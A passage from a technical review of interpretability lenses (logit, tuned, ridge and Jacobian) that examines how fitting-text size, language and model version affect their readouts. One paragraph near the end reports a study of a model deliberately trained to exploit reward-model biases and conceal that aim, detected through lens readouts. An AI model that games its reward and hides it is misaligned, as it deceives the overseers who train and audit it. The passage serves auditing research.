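where the $h_i$ are activations from the text and each $g_i$ depends on the lens's errors. Take a direction $u$ at right angles to all of these activations. Every product $h_i^\top u$ is zero, so $Au = u$, and along $u$ the matrix still does what the logit lens does. The activations from 1,280 tokens span at most 1,280 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,816 of the 4,096 unchanged, apart from any effect of weight decay. A ridge lens has a similar gap, except that its penalty sets the map to zero along the unseen directions. A backward pass measures the effect of a small change in every direction, whether or not any activation in the text points that way.

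A trained map can also memorise a small text. If the 1,280 activations are linearly independent, some matrix sends each of them exactly to its final vector. The training loss could then fall to zero even though the lens gives poor readouts on new text. Belrose and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a larger map, a new unembedding matrix for every layer. This took considerably more steps and a larger batch than training the affine map, and often led to worse predictions. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,000, such a matrix would have about 205 million entries, 12 times as many as the affine map.

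The figure of 65.5 million tokens comes from a fixed schedule of 250 training steps, so it doesn't establish that a tuned lens needs that many. Each token also provides a whole target distribution, which contains much more information than a single number.

There is little direct evidence about tuned lenses trained on too little text. *Exploring Tuned Lenses via Subspace Ablations*, an unfinished personal project, used the unembedding matrix to divide the lens's output space into directions with strong and weak effects on the scores, then ablated each group. With published tuned lenses, ablating the strong directions changed the predictions much more than ablating the weak ones, especially in later layers. With lenses trained on a small text subset, the difference disappeared. This result fits the argument above but is very weak evidence for it. The write-up gives no effect sizes or token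 counts, and it attributes the failure to lens quality and training distribution together, so the amount of text may not have been the cause.

### Why ten noisy texts can be enough

In the previous section's example, a concept's shared effect has length 1 and the part that varies between texts has length 10. Averaging over 10 texts reduces the varying part only to about 3.2, which is still three times the shared effect, so a lens averaged over 10 texts might be useless.

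But a lens scores one token direction at a time. Suppose the shared effect points along the direction for "Mars", while the noise spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions. The noise along any single token's direction is then typically $3.2/\sqrt{4096} = 0.05$. The largest of 100,000 such values would be only about 0.2, compared with 1 for "Mars", so "Mars" still ranks first. This calculation is optimistic, because noise in a real model is probably concentrated in certain directions and raises the scores of some groups of words more than others.

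It also assumes that no single text has an outsized influence. Gurnee and colleagues report that individual Jacobians are sometimes *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large ones can supply much of the average. Suppose that one entry of the matrix is 0.2 in 99% of texts and 20 in the remaining 1%. Its true average is about 0.4. If a lens is fitted on 10 texts, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is one of the rare texts, and the estimate is then 0.2. If any are, there is most likely just one, and the estimate is about 2.2. With 1,000 texts, the typical error falls to about 0.06.

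Heavy tails can also make a refit test misleading. In this example, two lenses fitted on separate samples of 10 texts would both miss the rare texts 82% of the time. In those cases, they would agree exactly on an entry that is half as large as it should be.

The concentration of energy in a few position pairs, described in the previous section, increases towards the later layers. Yan and colleagues argue that this concentration helps explain why the lens can stably read out valid concepts even though it averages over all later positions. This is plausible if the strongest pairs have similar effects from one text to the next. If their effects differ, concentration makes the average less stable because fewer pairs contribute to it.

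### Stable scores and changing words

The gains after 10 prompts are small when averaged over whole sets of test prompts, but the words for a single activation can take longer to settle. In the "Mars" example, the noise in the difference between two tokens' scores is about 0.07 with 10 texts. If their true scores are 1.00 and 0.97, a 10-text lens ranks the wrong token first about a third of the time, and two such lenses order the tokens differently about 44% of the time. With 1,000 texts, the noise falls to 0.007 and the order is almost always right.

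Pass@k hides most of these changes, so comparing two kinds of lens often requires less fitting text than quoting the top word from a particular transcript.

The same-language lenses that He and colleagues fitted on 100 texts each disagreed with each other on up to 10% of prompts. More text should reduce this disagreement, but the comparison of 100 and 300 texts per language suggested that it won't remove a difference that comes from fitting on two kinds of text.

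### A stability test on images

Saini and colleagues fitted a lens to a vision encoder, a model that processes images and doesn't produce words, and tested how much the lens changes with its fitting data. The table shows how much each refit's 64-dimensional subspace overlaps with that of the 100-image fit. The overlap expected by chance is 0.167.

| Refit | Overlap with the 100-image lens |
|---|---|
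| 10 images | 0.877 |
| 25 images | 0.916 |
| Disjoint halves, 50 images each | 0.935–0.963 |
| Different output target | 0.510 |

Comparing each half with the full fit makes the lens look more stable than it is, because each half supplies half of the images in the full fit and the samples therefore aren't independent. The full sensitivity matrix is roughly the midpoint between the matrices from the two halves, so the halves are about twice as far from each other as from the full matrix. For small differences, the shortfall from perfect overlap grows with the square of the distance, which makes it about four times as large between the two halves. If the choice of images were the only source of error, the halves would overlap each other by roughly 0.8, which is still far above chance but lower than the published comparison suggests.

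Changing the output target had the largest effect. When Saini and colleagues measured the features' effect on the next block of the encoder instead of the final output, the overlap was 0.510, and agreement with human ratings also fell. Changing the number of images had a much smaller effect as long as there were at least 10, so in this case the choice of target mattered more. The lens reads features after the first of 12 blocks, so using the next block as the target leaves out the last ten. Choosing between the final and penultimate layers of a language model is a much smaller change, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to that choice.

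In a separate check, the researchers refitted the lens with fresh image crops and random vectors. The sensitivity matrices differed by 8.4% of their size and the subspaces overlapped by 0.962, but each lens captured at least 99.65% of the sensitivity that the other captured. They also prove that the total sensitivity captured can be stable even when the individual directions aren't. For example, if two directions are almost equally important, a refit can rotate one into the other without changing how much the pair captures.

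The number of images Saini and colleagues use is a poor guide to how many texts a language lens needs. They square each effect before averaging, so effects with opposite signs add up. In a Jacobian lens for language, those effects cancel, and the lens depends on having enough text for them to do so.

### Prompt counts behind shared lenses

Publicly shared Jacobian lenses were fitted on between 25 prompts, as in Blank and colleagues' set, and 1,000. The *jspace-lenses* collection uses 75 or 100 WikiText prompts for each of five Gemma and Qwen models, and the *jacobian-lens* folder of ready-made lenses uses 100. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an online tool for trying out such lenses, recommends about 100 prompts for a first lens, although its released lenses use 1,000.

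Even lenses fitted on the same number of prompts can differ greatly in precision. A second collection, also called *jspace-lenses*, includes a Llama 3.1 lens fitted on 1,000 prompts with 32 random vectors each, which takes 32,000 backward passes. An exact lens for the same model would need 40,960 passes for only 10 prompts. If the random vectors consist of independent values of +1 and −1, they add an expected squared error of about 13% (4,096/32,000) of the average squared size of one text's matrix. For 10 exact matrices from independent texts, the squared error is at most 10% of the same quantity. By this measure, the 1,000-prompt lens may be slightly less precise than an exact 10-prompt lens, although it covers a much wider range of text.

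*Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* reports fitting a lens on 1,000 prompts, which took about 74 minutes on four machines with four graphics processors each. But the published diagnostics come from a 100-prompt pilot. For a prompt about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, the pilot lens ranks "欧元" (Chinese for "euro"), "currency" and "euros" among its top tokens at layer 27. The author suggests rerunning the diagnostics on the full lens, which would also show whether these words stay among the top tokens with ten times as much fitting text.

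The same lens allows an even better check, because its author made it by merging four lenses, each fitted on a different set of 250 prompts. Comparing those four in pairs would give six refit comparisons without any further fitting. The noise between two 250-prompt lenses is typically twice that between two 1,000-prompt lenses, so these comparisons would probably overstate how much the words change between full-size fits.

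## Does the language of the fitting text change the answer?

Adding more text of the same kind makes a Jacobian lens more stable, but it doesn't show what a lens fitted on another kind of text would give. He et al. fitted lenses on English, Chinese and German web pages and applied them to the same stored activations, and the lenses often ranked different words first. For nearly half of the prompts on one model, the English lens gave mostly words in Latin script while the Chinese lens gave mostly Chinese characters. This dependence on the fitting language matters for the debate about whether language models compute in English whatever language they are reading, because much of the evidence is the language of the words that lenses show.

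### Same activation, different top word

The English and Chinese comparisons, on Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, use the 80 prompts from the second section. The comparison with German uses 90 prompts and leaves out cognates, since a word spelled alike in both languages can't reveal a difference. The table shows how often two lenses ranked different tokens first, and its last two rows give the refit baseline for Ministral. Column headings give the Qwen layer, then the Ministral layer.

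| Lenses compared | Texts per lens | 21 / 22 | 24 / 26 | 26 / 28 | 29 / 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English and Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese Jacobian | 300 | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen, English and German Jacobian | 100 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen, English and German Jacobian | 300 | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese ridge | 100 | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
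| Qwen, English Jacobian and English ridge | 100 | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese Jacobian, pair 1 | 100 | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese Jacobian, pair 2 | 100 | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral, two English Jacobian | 100 | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral, two Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The Ministral rows are the strongest evidence. At layer 22, the English and Chinese lenses disagree on all 80 prompts in both pairs, while two lenses fitted on the same language disagree on at most 10%. After subtracting the larger of the two refit rates at each layer, the change of language still accounts for 59 to 90 percentage points of disagreement.

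Qwen has no refits, but sampling noise probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement between its English and Chinese lenses. Tripling the fitting text should cut that noise by about 40%, yet doing so changed no rate by more than five points, or four prompts.

Lenses fitted on English and German text also disagree, so the effect doesn't require a different script. At layer 29, though, they disagree on fewer than 30% of prompts, while the English and Chinese lenses still disagree on more than 60%. The two comparisons use different prompts, so the gap may not be due to the languages.

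The ridge lenses have the highest disagreement rate on Qwen, 94% at layer 24, but this figure needs more caution than the others. Some of it may be noise, because there are no ridge refits and a regression needs far more text than an average of derivatives. By layer 29 the ridge lenses disagree on only 24% of prompts, compared with 62% for the Jacobian lenses. One possible reason is that a Jacobian lens also counts effects on later positions. English text continues in English and Chinese text in Chinese, so the language of the corpus affects the average even close to the output. A ridge lens fitted to the final vector at the same position would include less of this effect. Fitting a same-position Jacobian lens in each language would test this explanation.

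Changing the lens type while keeping the English corpus fixed has an effect of similar size. The English Jacobian lens and the English ridge lens disagree on 49% to 92% of prompts.

Different top tokens can be in the same language, so He and colleagues also counted scripts. For each Qwen prompt, they found the most common script across the four layers. On 39 of 80 prompts, this was Latin for the English lens and Chinese for the Chinese lens. Control prompts whose expected answer is the same in both languages, such as a digit, showed no such split, so the Chinese lens doesn't put Chinese characters in every readout. When the lenses were fitted on 300 texts, the split was less frequent, although they disagreed about as often as before. The apparent language may therefore depend less on the corpus in a lens fitted on the usual 1,000 texts, which is worth testing before applying the result to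 such a lens.

### How Sparse Readout Prism splits a score

Every token has its own row in the unembedding matrix, so a count of different top tokens treats "London" and "伦敦" as no more alike than "London" and "spoon". *Sparse Readout Prism* (SRP) is a method by He and colleagues for measuring what two tokens' scores have in common.

It begins with the rows themselves, before any prompt. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild its inputs from a few reusable pieces, takes the rows of the unembedding matrix as its inputs. The pieces are the features from the second section, written here as directions $d_i$. The row $w_v$ for token $v$ becomes

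$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the row, and $r_v$ is the part of the row that the features don't capture. Ministral's dictionary has 131,072 features, and each row may use at most 256 of them.

Now suppose a lens has turned an activation into the vector $\tilde h$, ready for unembedding. The score of token $v$ is the dot product of $\tilde h$ with $w_v$, so the score splits in the same way as the row:

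$$\tilde h\cdot w_v = \tilde h\cdot\mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(\tilde h\cdot d_i) + \tilde h\cdot r_v$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution, which is the amount of the feature in the token's row times how strongly the activation points along the feature after the lens transforms it. The first factor depends only on the token, and the second depends on the activation and the lens. The term with $\mu$ is the same for every token in a given readout. Because the formula keeps the leftover term, the parts always add up to the true score.

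For example, when Ministral reads "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the logit lens gives "city" at earlier layers and "Paris" at later ones. General city features support "city". Features for France and for major cities contribute to the score of "Paris", as do features for the spelling "par" at a later layer.

In the capital-of-the-UK example, the same feature contributes most to both "London" and "伦敦". Under the formula, this means that the two tokens' rows are similar along that feature's direction and that both lenses turn the activation towards it.

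### What the two lenses share

The *dominant feature*, as He and colleagues define it, is the one with the largest contribution, ignoring sign. For the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses on Qwen at layer 26, the top tokens differ on 41 of 80 prompts (51%), but the dominant feature is the same on 60 (75%). Only 39 prompts have the same top token, so at least 21 of those 60 must have different top tokens. At this layer, then, about half or more of the 41 disagreements resemble the London case.

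At layer 21, the lenses' top tokens differ on 64 prompts, but their dominant feature matches on only 21, so they share a dominant feature on at most a third of the prompts where their top tokens differ. On Ministral at layer 22, where the top tokens always differ, the dominant feature also differs on 55% to 56% of prompts. The ridge lenses for English and Chinese share a dominant feature on only 11% of prompts at layer 21. In every comparison across languages, matches are rarest at the earliest layer tested. These early layers also matter most for hidden intermediates, so a researcher can't assume that two lenses with different top tokens there show the same concept in different languages.

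Matching dominant features is a rough test. It can miss a similarity because one concept may occupy several features. In another of the paper's examples, three separate features for forms of "delete" contribute to the same score, so two translations could have different dominant features that mean much the same. The test can also overstate a similarity because the dominant feature may supply little of the score. Across six models, a typical score needs between 65 and 107 features to account for 80% of the contributions.

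Comparing the whole lists of contributions is therefore more informative. On Qwen activations where the top tokens differ, the English and Chinese lists have an average cosine similarity of 0.54, which falls to 0.44 after removing both dominant features. Both values are well above the floor of 0.10 for different concepts, but the lists still differ considerably. Over all Ministral prompts and layers, including those where the top tokens agree, the average similarity is about 0.70 across languages and 0.98 to 0.99 between refits in the same language, so the fitting language changes more than the spelling of the top word.

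### How accurate is the split?

He and colleagues measured what the features miss by rebuilding 8,009 differences between pairs of scores on six models without the residual term. The median error was 10.1% of the true difference, and the average error was 0.69 logits. The rebuilt difference favoured the right token 92.6% of the time. The best simpler method, a regression on neighbouring rows, had a median error of 28.9%.

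The errors matter most when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Among the smallest score differences, SRP got the sign right and came within 50% of the true value only 23% of the time. Two translations of one word will often have nearly equal scores, so the features alone are a poor guide to which one scores higher. The exact scores already show that, and SRP is more useful for showing what the two scores share.

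These error figures don't apply directly to the lens comparisons, because He and colleagues measured them on vectors from the end of the model, which no fitted lens had transformed. For Qwen, they also used a dictionary that allows 256 features per row, whereas the lens comparison allows 128. The only dictionary they list as trained for Qwen3.5-9B at 128 captures 62% of the variation in the rows, compared with 86% for the largest one at 256. On Ministral, the lens comparison uses the larger kind of dictionary, and a smaller one gave similar overlap between the languages.

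SRP itself depends partly on English text, a further problem that the paper doesn't discuss. During training, half of the rows are sampled with weights based on how often each token ranks highly on English WikiText passages, and an extra loss term protects the scores of top tokens on such passages. The training doesn't depend on the texts used to fit the lenses, but it probably gives Chinese rows less weight than English ones. Training a second dictionary with Chinese passages would show whether the matches depend on this.

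### A top word that flips with the language mix

An example with invented numbers shows how small a change can be enough to switch the language of a readout. Suppose the features for the city of London, English word forms and Chinese word forms are at right angles to one another. The rows for "London" and "伦敦" each contain 1 unit of the city feature. The "London" row also contains half a unit of the English feature, and the "伦敦" row contains half a unit of the Chinese one.

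A lens fitted on English turns an activation into a vector with 8 units along the city feature, 2 along the English feature and 0 along the Chinese feature. A lens fitted on Chinese turns the same activation into a vector with 8, 0 and 2 units. A Jacobian lens is an average, so a lens fitted on a mixture with an English share $p$ gives $8$, $2p$ and $2(1-p)$. The score of "London" is $8 + p$, and the score of "伦敦" is $9 - p$.

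| English share of the fitting text | "London" | "伦敦" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 8 | London |
| 75% | 8.75 | 8.25 | London |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.5 | tie |
| 25% | 8.25 | 8.75 | 伦敦 |
| 0% | 8 | 9 | 伦敦 |

For every mix, the city feature supplies at least 89% of each score, and a row for "Manchester" with half as much of that feature would score 4. So the conclusion that the model has arrived at London holds for any mix, but the apparent language depends entirely on the mix. With English text alone, the readout would seem to clearly favor English, because the lens gives "London" 2.7 times the probability of "伦敦".

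The activation in this example doesn't encode a language. Suppose it also contained 3 units along the English feature, and these reached the output in both English and Chinese text. "London" would then score $9.5 + p$ and beat "伦敦" for every mix, even purely Chinese fitting text. An English top word is therefore much stronger evidence of English in the activation when the lens was fitted on Chinese text than when it was fitted on English text.

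### Do models compute in English?

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, and the word "Chinese". When they swapped the lens directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed to 长 ("long"). They conclude that the model in some sense "thinks in English" in those layers and keeps a separate record of the language it should answer in.

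The lens was fitted on text that resembles pretraining data, which is probably mostly English, so the readout alone could be another London case. If a second lens fitted on Chinese text gave 大, that wouldn't be evidence against the model working in English. Suppose the model does work with an English "big" and translates it in its last layers. In Chinese text, a little more of the English "big" then makes 大 more likely at the output, so a Jacobian lens fitted on Chinese learns to turn "big" into 大. A fitted lens replaces the layers where translation might happen, so it can give a readout in the language of the fitting text whether or not the model translates there.

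The logit lens avoids this problem because it needs no fitting and skips the later layers. In Gurnee and colleagues' side-by-side comparison on a multilingual prompt, it also gives "opposite", then "big" or "large", and then the answer, so the fitting text can't be the only source of the English words. The tuned lens gives the final answer on the same prompt, with "big" ranked lower at some layers, so using that lens instead would have given a different impression.

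The swap is better evidence that the model uses the concept than that the concept is in English. In his *Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects the tokens for one word in two languages to point in similar directions and to differ mainly by a vector for the language. Write the directions for "big" and "long" as $b + e$ and $l + e$, where $e$ is the part they share because both are English. With the formula from the second section, a swap changes the activation by

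$$(c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s) = (c_s - c_t)(l - b),$$

where $v_s$ is the direction for "big", $v_t$ the direction for "long", and $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the amounts of each in the activation. The English part has cancelled. Swapping 大 for 长 moves the activation along the same line, because the Chinese part cancels too. If the two directions in each pair are also equally long, the English and Chinese swaps are exactly the same intervention. Real directions won't divide this cleanly, but the closer they come, the less the success of an English swap shows about English. One would have to run both swaps and find that the English one works better.

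Nanda and his colleagues included that comparison in their replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. As one baseline, they read or swapped the intermediate's Chinese token instead of its English one. They count the multilingual result as replicated for both readouts and interventions, which suggests that the English directions did better. But their small fitting sample came mostly from the Pile, which is almost entirely English. A lens fitted on so little Chinese may have poor directions for Chinese tokens, so the comparison needs repeating with a lens fitted on Chinese.

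Nanda also suspects that Chinese models work in a mixture of Chinese and English, and readouts from the same lens provide some support. When Qwen read ambiguous lines of English poetry, the readouts included Chinese tokens such as 什么意思, roughly "what meaning". Fitting a lens on mostly English text therefore doesn't force its readouts into English. One possible explanation is that Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases like this one, while a lens can't show an English phrase as one token if the vocabulary splits it into several.

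The absence of a language from a readout can be just as hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated auditor Jacobian lens readouts from a conversation in which Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The auditor had to judge whether the model represented the user as Russian before the first cultural cue, the word "vodka". It found no specifically Russian tokens at the earlier positions and answered no. The reference answer, which came from a different interpretability method, was yes, though Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge it may be wrong. If a lens fitted on text with more Russian showed Russian words at those positions, the auditor's answer would have depended on the fitting text.

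### Longer rows for English words

Nanda suggests another possible reason that English words appear in lens outputs, which would apply to both fitted and unfitted lenses. English tokens may have longer rows in the unembedding matrix, perhaps because they are more common. A token's score is proportional to the length of its row, so the scores of tokens with longer rows vary more, and those tokens are more likely to rank among the top few.

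A small difference in length can have a large effect on which tokens rank highest. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 English and 50,000 Chinese tokens, and the activation is unrelated to any of them. Their scores are random and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for Chinese tokens and 1.1 for English ones. On average, about seven English tokens score above 4, but fewer than two Chinese tokens do. The top of the list would then have about four English tokens for every Chinese one.

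Row length can't explain what He and colleagues found. Their English and Chinese lenses use the same unembedding matrix, so English rows are equally long in both, yet the prevailing script changed on nearly half of the prompts. But row length and fitting text can jointly affect which word comes first. In the invented London example, making the row for "London" 10% longer gives it a score of $1.1(8 + p)$, against $9 - p$ for the other word. "London" then comes first whenever more than about 10% of the fitting text is English, instead of more than 50%. The effect is this large because the extra length multiplies the large part of the score that the two words share.

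For open models, anyone can compare the average row lengths of English and Chinese tokens. Dividing each score by the length of its row would remove the effect of row length, but the readout would then score words differently from the model.

### What the unfitted lens adds

He and colleagues warn against inferring the language of a computation from a readout, citing the Claude paper and two earlier works. The two earlier works used the logit lens, which isn't fitted to a corpus, so the choice of fitting text doesn't directly affect their readouts.

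Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied the Llama-2 models, whose training text was mostly English. They wrote prompts in other languages that had one correct single-token continuation, and tracked that continuation across layers. In the early layers, the activations were far from any sensible output. In the middle layers, they could decode the correct word, but its English version was more probable than the version in the prompt's language until near the final layer. They interpret the middle stage as a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, which is a weaker claim than saying the model thinks in English.

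The comparison is between the English and non-English versions of the correct word, so irrelevant English words at the top of the list don't distort the result. A difference in row length between the two versions could still distort it, but the difference would have to be small enough for the version in the prompt's language to score higher at the end. Checking the lengths of those rows would show how much of the middle stage the difference could explain.

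Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?*, applied the logit lens to French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. Words that carry much of the meaning tended to appear in a form close to English before the model produced them in the target language. Steering the models also worked better with vectors computed from English text than with vectors computed from text in the language of the prompt and answer. The steering result doesn't use a lens, so neither the fitting text nor the length of the rows can explain it. But English vectors might work better only because the models have seen more English, which could make an average over English prompts a cleaner estimate of the concept. Comparing English and non-English vectors that identify the concept equally well in new text could test this.

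## Does a lens work on text or models it was not fitted on?

Researchers usually also use a lens on kinds of text they did not fit it on. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens on text that resembles pretraining data, then used it on chats, coding tasks and a protein sequence. Other researchers fit a lens on a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, and use it on the assistant that developers later train from that model. Reusing a lens saves the work of refitting it, but if it fits the new text or model badly, the resulting readouts can be mistaken for a finding about the model.

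### Unfamiliar text

Gurnee and colleagues found that corpus restrictions, such as leaving out the first several tokens, didn't help. These restrictions remove positions from the same pretraining-like text, so they don't show how a lens fitted only on code or only on chat would differ from the default. A comparison of English, Chinese and German by He and colleagues shows that the choice of text can matter a lot, but all of their text came from web pages.

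An experiment across layers suggests that comparing the covariance matrices of activations could predict, with little compute, whether a trained lens will transfer. These matrices record how strongly each direction varies and which directions vary together. Belrose and colleagues applied the tuned lens map for each layer of Pythia 12B to activations from the other layers and measured how much the loss rose. It rose only a little for nearby layers, and it rose more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less alike (rank correlation −0.78). It also rose more when a map was moved from a layer with a few extremely variable dimensions to a layer without them than when it was moved the other way.

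Before relying on a tuned or ridge lens, a researcher could compare the covariance of the fitting text with that of the new text in the same way. This comparison may predict transfer between texts less well than it predicts transfer between layers. It also suits a Jacobian lens less well, because that lens averages derivatives and doesn't use the covariance.

Many findings rest on a difference between two readouts, which unfamiliar text affects less than it affects a single readout. For example, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models (which score an assistant's answers during training) and to hide this aim. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's top 25 on all three kinds of prompt tested, including neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared there for a baseline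 model without the hidden aim. If the fitting text had caused the lens to put "reward" near the top of every chat readout, the word should have appeared for the baseline too. Comparing two models on the same prompts therefore removes much of the problem of unfamiliar text, but it requires a lens that works on both models.

### Images

Images are a harder test. A vision-language model divides an image into patches, which a vision encoder and a small connector network turn into vectors that enter the language model in place of words. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, trained tuned lenses only on these image positions, about 1.15 million of them from 2,000 images. They had GPT-5 judge whether any of a lens's top five words related to the patch or the rest of the image. The table shows the share of patches that passed, averaged over layers. The last column is for their own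 method, which describes a patch by the most similar activations from text.

| Language model and vision encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Change in points | Nearest text activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | −9.1 | 72.3% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | −3.4 | 74.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | −0.8 | 77.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | +1.8 | 62.3% |

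A lens trained on image positions scored at most 1.8 points above the logit lens and as much as 9.1 points below it. On the OLMo model, the tuned lens did better than the logit lens in early layers but 31 to 44 points worse in layers 24 to 31.

Too little data may be part of the reason, since the standard recipe uses 57 times as many tokens, but the training target may also matter. When Krojer and colleagues trained the connectors, they scored the model's predictions of the caption but not its predictions at image positions. The tuned lens learns to match the model's output at those image positions, and that training did not reward output there for describing the patch. Comparing the lens with the model's final output on new images could separate the two explanations. A close match would suggest that the target is the cause, while a poor match would suggest the amount of data or the way the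 lens was trained.

The last column shows that a method based only on text can describe image patches. The method stores activations for words in about 3 million image captions and finds the ones with the highest cosine similarity to the patch. Patches that had just entered the language model were most similar to text activations from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. A map fitted on text for the first layer is therefore probably a poor choice for patches in that layer, and the map for layer 8 might work better. Patch vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors, so a constant learned from text could have almost no effect on them.

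Even this method depends on its corpus, though the amount of text matters little. Keeping only 1% of the stored activations lowered the average share of interpretable patches across three model pairs from 72% to 67%. The kind of text may matter more. Nouns make up 45–50% of the matches, which Krojer and colleagues acknowledge may partly reflect captions that mostly name objects.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) fitted tuned lenses for three vision-language models on the Pile, a text dataset. They then asked the models questions about images, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", and applied the lens where the model was about to answer. This is a text position, so its activation should be closer to the fitting data than that of an image patch.

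Researchers kept only the lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer and trained simple classifiers to recover facts about the image from them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier recovered the colour of the object in question 62% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. Accuracy was 14% using the model's final scores for "yes" and "no", and 85% using the full activation at the best layer.

The result holds even if the lens is poorly fitted. If a classifier can recover the colour from the lens's scores, the activations must contain it, because they are the lens's only source of information about the image. A poor fit can only lose information. But Fedzechkina and colleagues also compare the lens's scores with an equally long list of the model's highest final scores, which gives 85% on the same colour task. This comparison depends partly on how the lens was fitted, since a lens fitted on image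 questions might preserve more or less information.

Fedzechkina and colleagues' claims about how an answer develops depend even more on the fit. The lens's answer switches between "yes" and "no" more often across layers when the image is noisy or the object is inconspicuous. The researchers suggest that both conditions prolong the model's deliberation. But noise might only bring the scores for "yes" and "no" closer together, and then a small error in the lens would be enough to switch its answer. The researchers also checked that the lens's probability of "yes" changes systematically with noise and with how conspicuous the object is. This shows that the lens picks up relevant information, but not that the switches happen in the model. Refitting the lens on separate image questions, as Chlenski and colleagues did with BoolQ, would be a better check.

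### From a base model to its later versions

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested whether a tuned lens transfers between model versions, using LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They trained one lens on each model, both on text sampled from RedPajama, an open replication of LLaMA's training data, and then applied both lenses to Vicuna. The LLaMA lens kept its matrices and constants but used Vicuna's unembedding matrix.

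The paper found no significant difference between the lenses on a set of chat conversations. On RedPajama, the transferred lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was higher by at most 0.3 bits per byte. The paper concludes that fine-tuning minimally affects the representations the lens uses, which reduces the need to train a new lens for each fine-tuned model.

The worst case of 0.3 bits per byte is more than 1 bit per token, since an English token averages about four bytes. That is about twice the divergence between a 90–10 split and a 50–50 split in the first section's example.

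The penalty appeared on ordinary text but not on chat, even though Vicuna was fine-tuned for chat. One possible explanation is that Vicuna's own lens had an advantage on RedPajama because it was fitted there, and lost it on chat, which was new to both lenses. If so, a lens fitted on Vicuna's chats might still do better on chat than the transferred lens, and comparing the two would test this.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied three checkpoints of the open model Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of post-training. The first follows supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), the second direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and the third reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Dalton used a Jacobian lens fitted on the base model with 616 sequences of 128 tokens,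 and did not refit it for any of the three.

Every readout also uses an *output head*, the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, and post-training can change this head too. Dalton therefore tried the base lens both with each checkpoint's own head and with the base model's head. The test used 30 steps from written-out additions, such as "8 + 1 (carry) = 9". The table shows the median rank of the next number in the layer 23 readout.

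| Position and output head | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the carried digit, checkpoint's own head | 1,136 | 33,643 | 49,591 |
| Before the carried digit, base head | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Before the result, checkpoint's own head | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Before the result, base head | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the base head, the carried digit typically ranks second, but with the final checkpoint's own head it ranks about where a random ordering of Olmo's roughly 100,000 tokens would put it. A few tokens later, just before the result, the choice of head hardly matters.

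In the Vicuna result, by contrast, a transferred lens worked well with the fine-tuned model's own unembedding matrix. The two studies used different models and lenses. Belrose and colleagues also averaged over all the tokens in a large sample of text, so a failure at a few positions would barely change the average. Dalton chose steps that strongly influenced the model's later predictions, so failures may be rarer in ordinary text.

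Dalton uses the base head when comparing checkpoints, so the readout shows roughly what the base model's later layers would produce from a new checkpoint's activation. This might differ from what the new checkpoint's own later layers would produce.

Another of Dalton's examples shows how hard such readouts are to interpret. Just before the result of "6+8+1=15", the lens assigns a higher probability to 14, the total without the carry, than to 15. This happens for the base model and all three later checkpoints, so transferring the lens to other checkpoints can't be the only cause. But the probability of 14 falls from 37% for the base model to 10% after SFT and 3% for the last two checkpoints, and the probability of 15 falls from 7.5% to about 1%. Post-training may have weakened the representation of both numbers in the activations, or the base lens may fit the later checkpoints less well.

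In Dalton's broader comparison, the lens readouts change more during DPO than during reinforcement learning. Among the layers and positions tested, they change most in the late layer, at the position just before the carried digit. Distances measured directly between the checkpoints' activations follow the same pattern, so it isn't only a product of the lens. These distances can't show whether a change affects particular words.

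### Did the model change, or only the fit?

A lens fitted on the base model may fit a later checkpoint badly. Refitting the lens for each checkpoint only partly solves this, because a new top word could then come from a change in the activation or a change in the lens.

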